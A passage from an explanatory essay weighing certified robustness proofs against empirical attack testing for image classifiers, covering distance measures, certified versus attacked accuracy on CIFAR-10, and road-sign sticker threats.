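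They also object that a certificate covers only one measure of change, but they overstate the problem when they say an attacker can negate it by using another. An L2 radius of R also protects against every L-infinity change up to R divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. This is how 0.64 became 2.9/255 on the small image. For a given R, that protection shrinks as images get larger, and some changes aren't captured well by any of these distances. Turning a sign by a few degrees can alter a large share of the pixel values while looking trivial to a driver.

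Another objection is that certificates can guide attackers by revealing the radius within which searching is pointless. This saves attackers effort but creates no new weakness, and developers can reduce the problem by not showing the radius to users.

Cullen and colleagues fear that buyers will take the word "guaranteed" to mean full protection, neglect other precautions and end up with "security theater". They support this mainly by comparison with privacy technology and offer no study of people who bought or used certified models, so the size of the effect is unknown. The risk is still plausible, because a buyer who reads "certified robust" has no reason to suspect that the certificate may cover only changes too small to see. Developers can reduce the risk by stating how distance is measured, the certified radius, the share of test inputs covered and the chance that a certificate is false.

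### A narrow proof or a failed attack

Defenders of certification can reply that incomplete protection is still protection, and that a proof is better evidence than a failed attack. Cullen and colleagues accept the first point but think overconfidence is likely to cancel the benefit. Overconfidence is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it does not make the proof weaker evidence for what it covers.

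Cohen and colleagues argue that an unsuccessful attack shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example. A new attack can lower a model's leaderboard score, as one did for MeanSparse, but it can't disprove a valid certificate.

However, certified accuracy tends to be lower than accuracy measured under attack. The 20 models in Bunzel's comparison for an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 averaged 76.4% accuracy under attack, while the smoothed classifier in the table above had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at the same distance. A new attack could lower the first figure but not the second. A hospital worried about slight edits to its scans might reasonably accept the lower figure if larger edits would be noticed and the certified model is accurate enough on ordinary scans.

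For road-sign classifiers, robustness proofs and attack tests usually address different threats. A proof about invisible pixel changes does not help predict a sticker's effect, so a month of failed sticker attacks by an independent team is more useful to a carmaker, even though it does not prove the classifier is robust. The case for relying on a proof is strongest when the proof covers what an attacker would actually do, as it does for malware detectors that no amount of added harmless code can fool.
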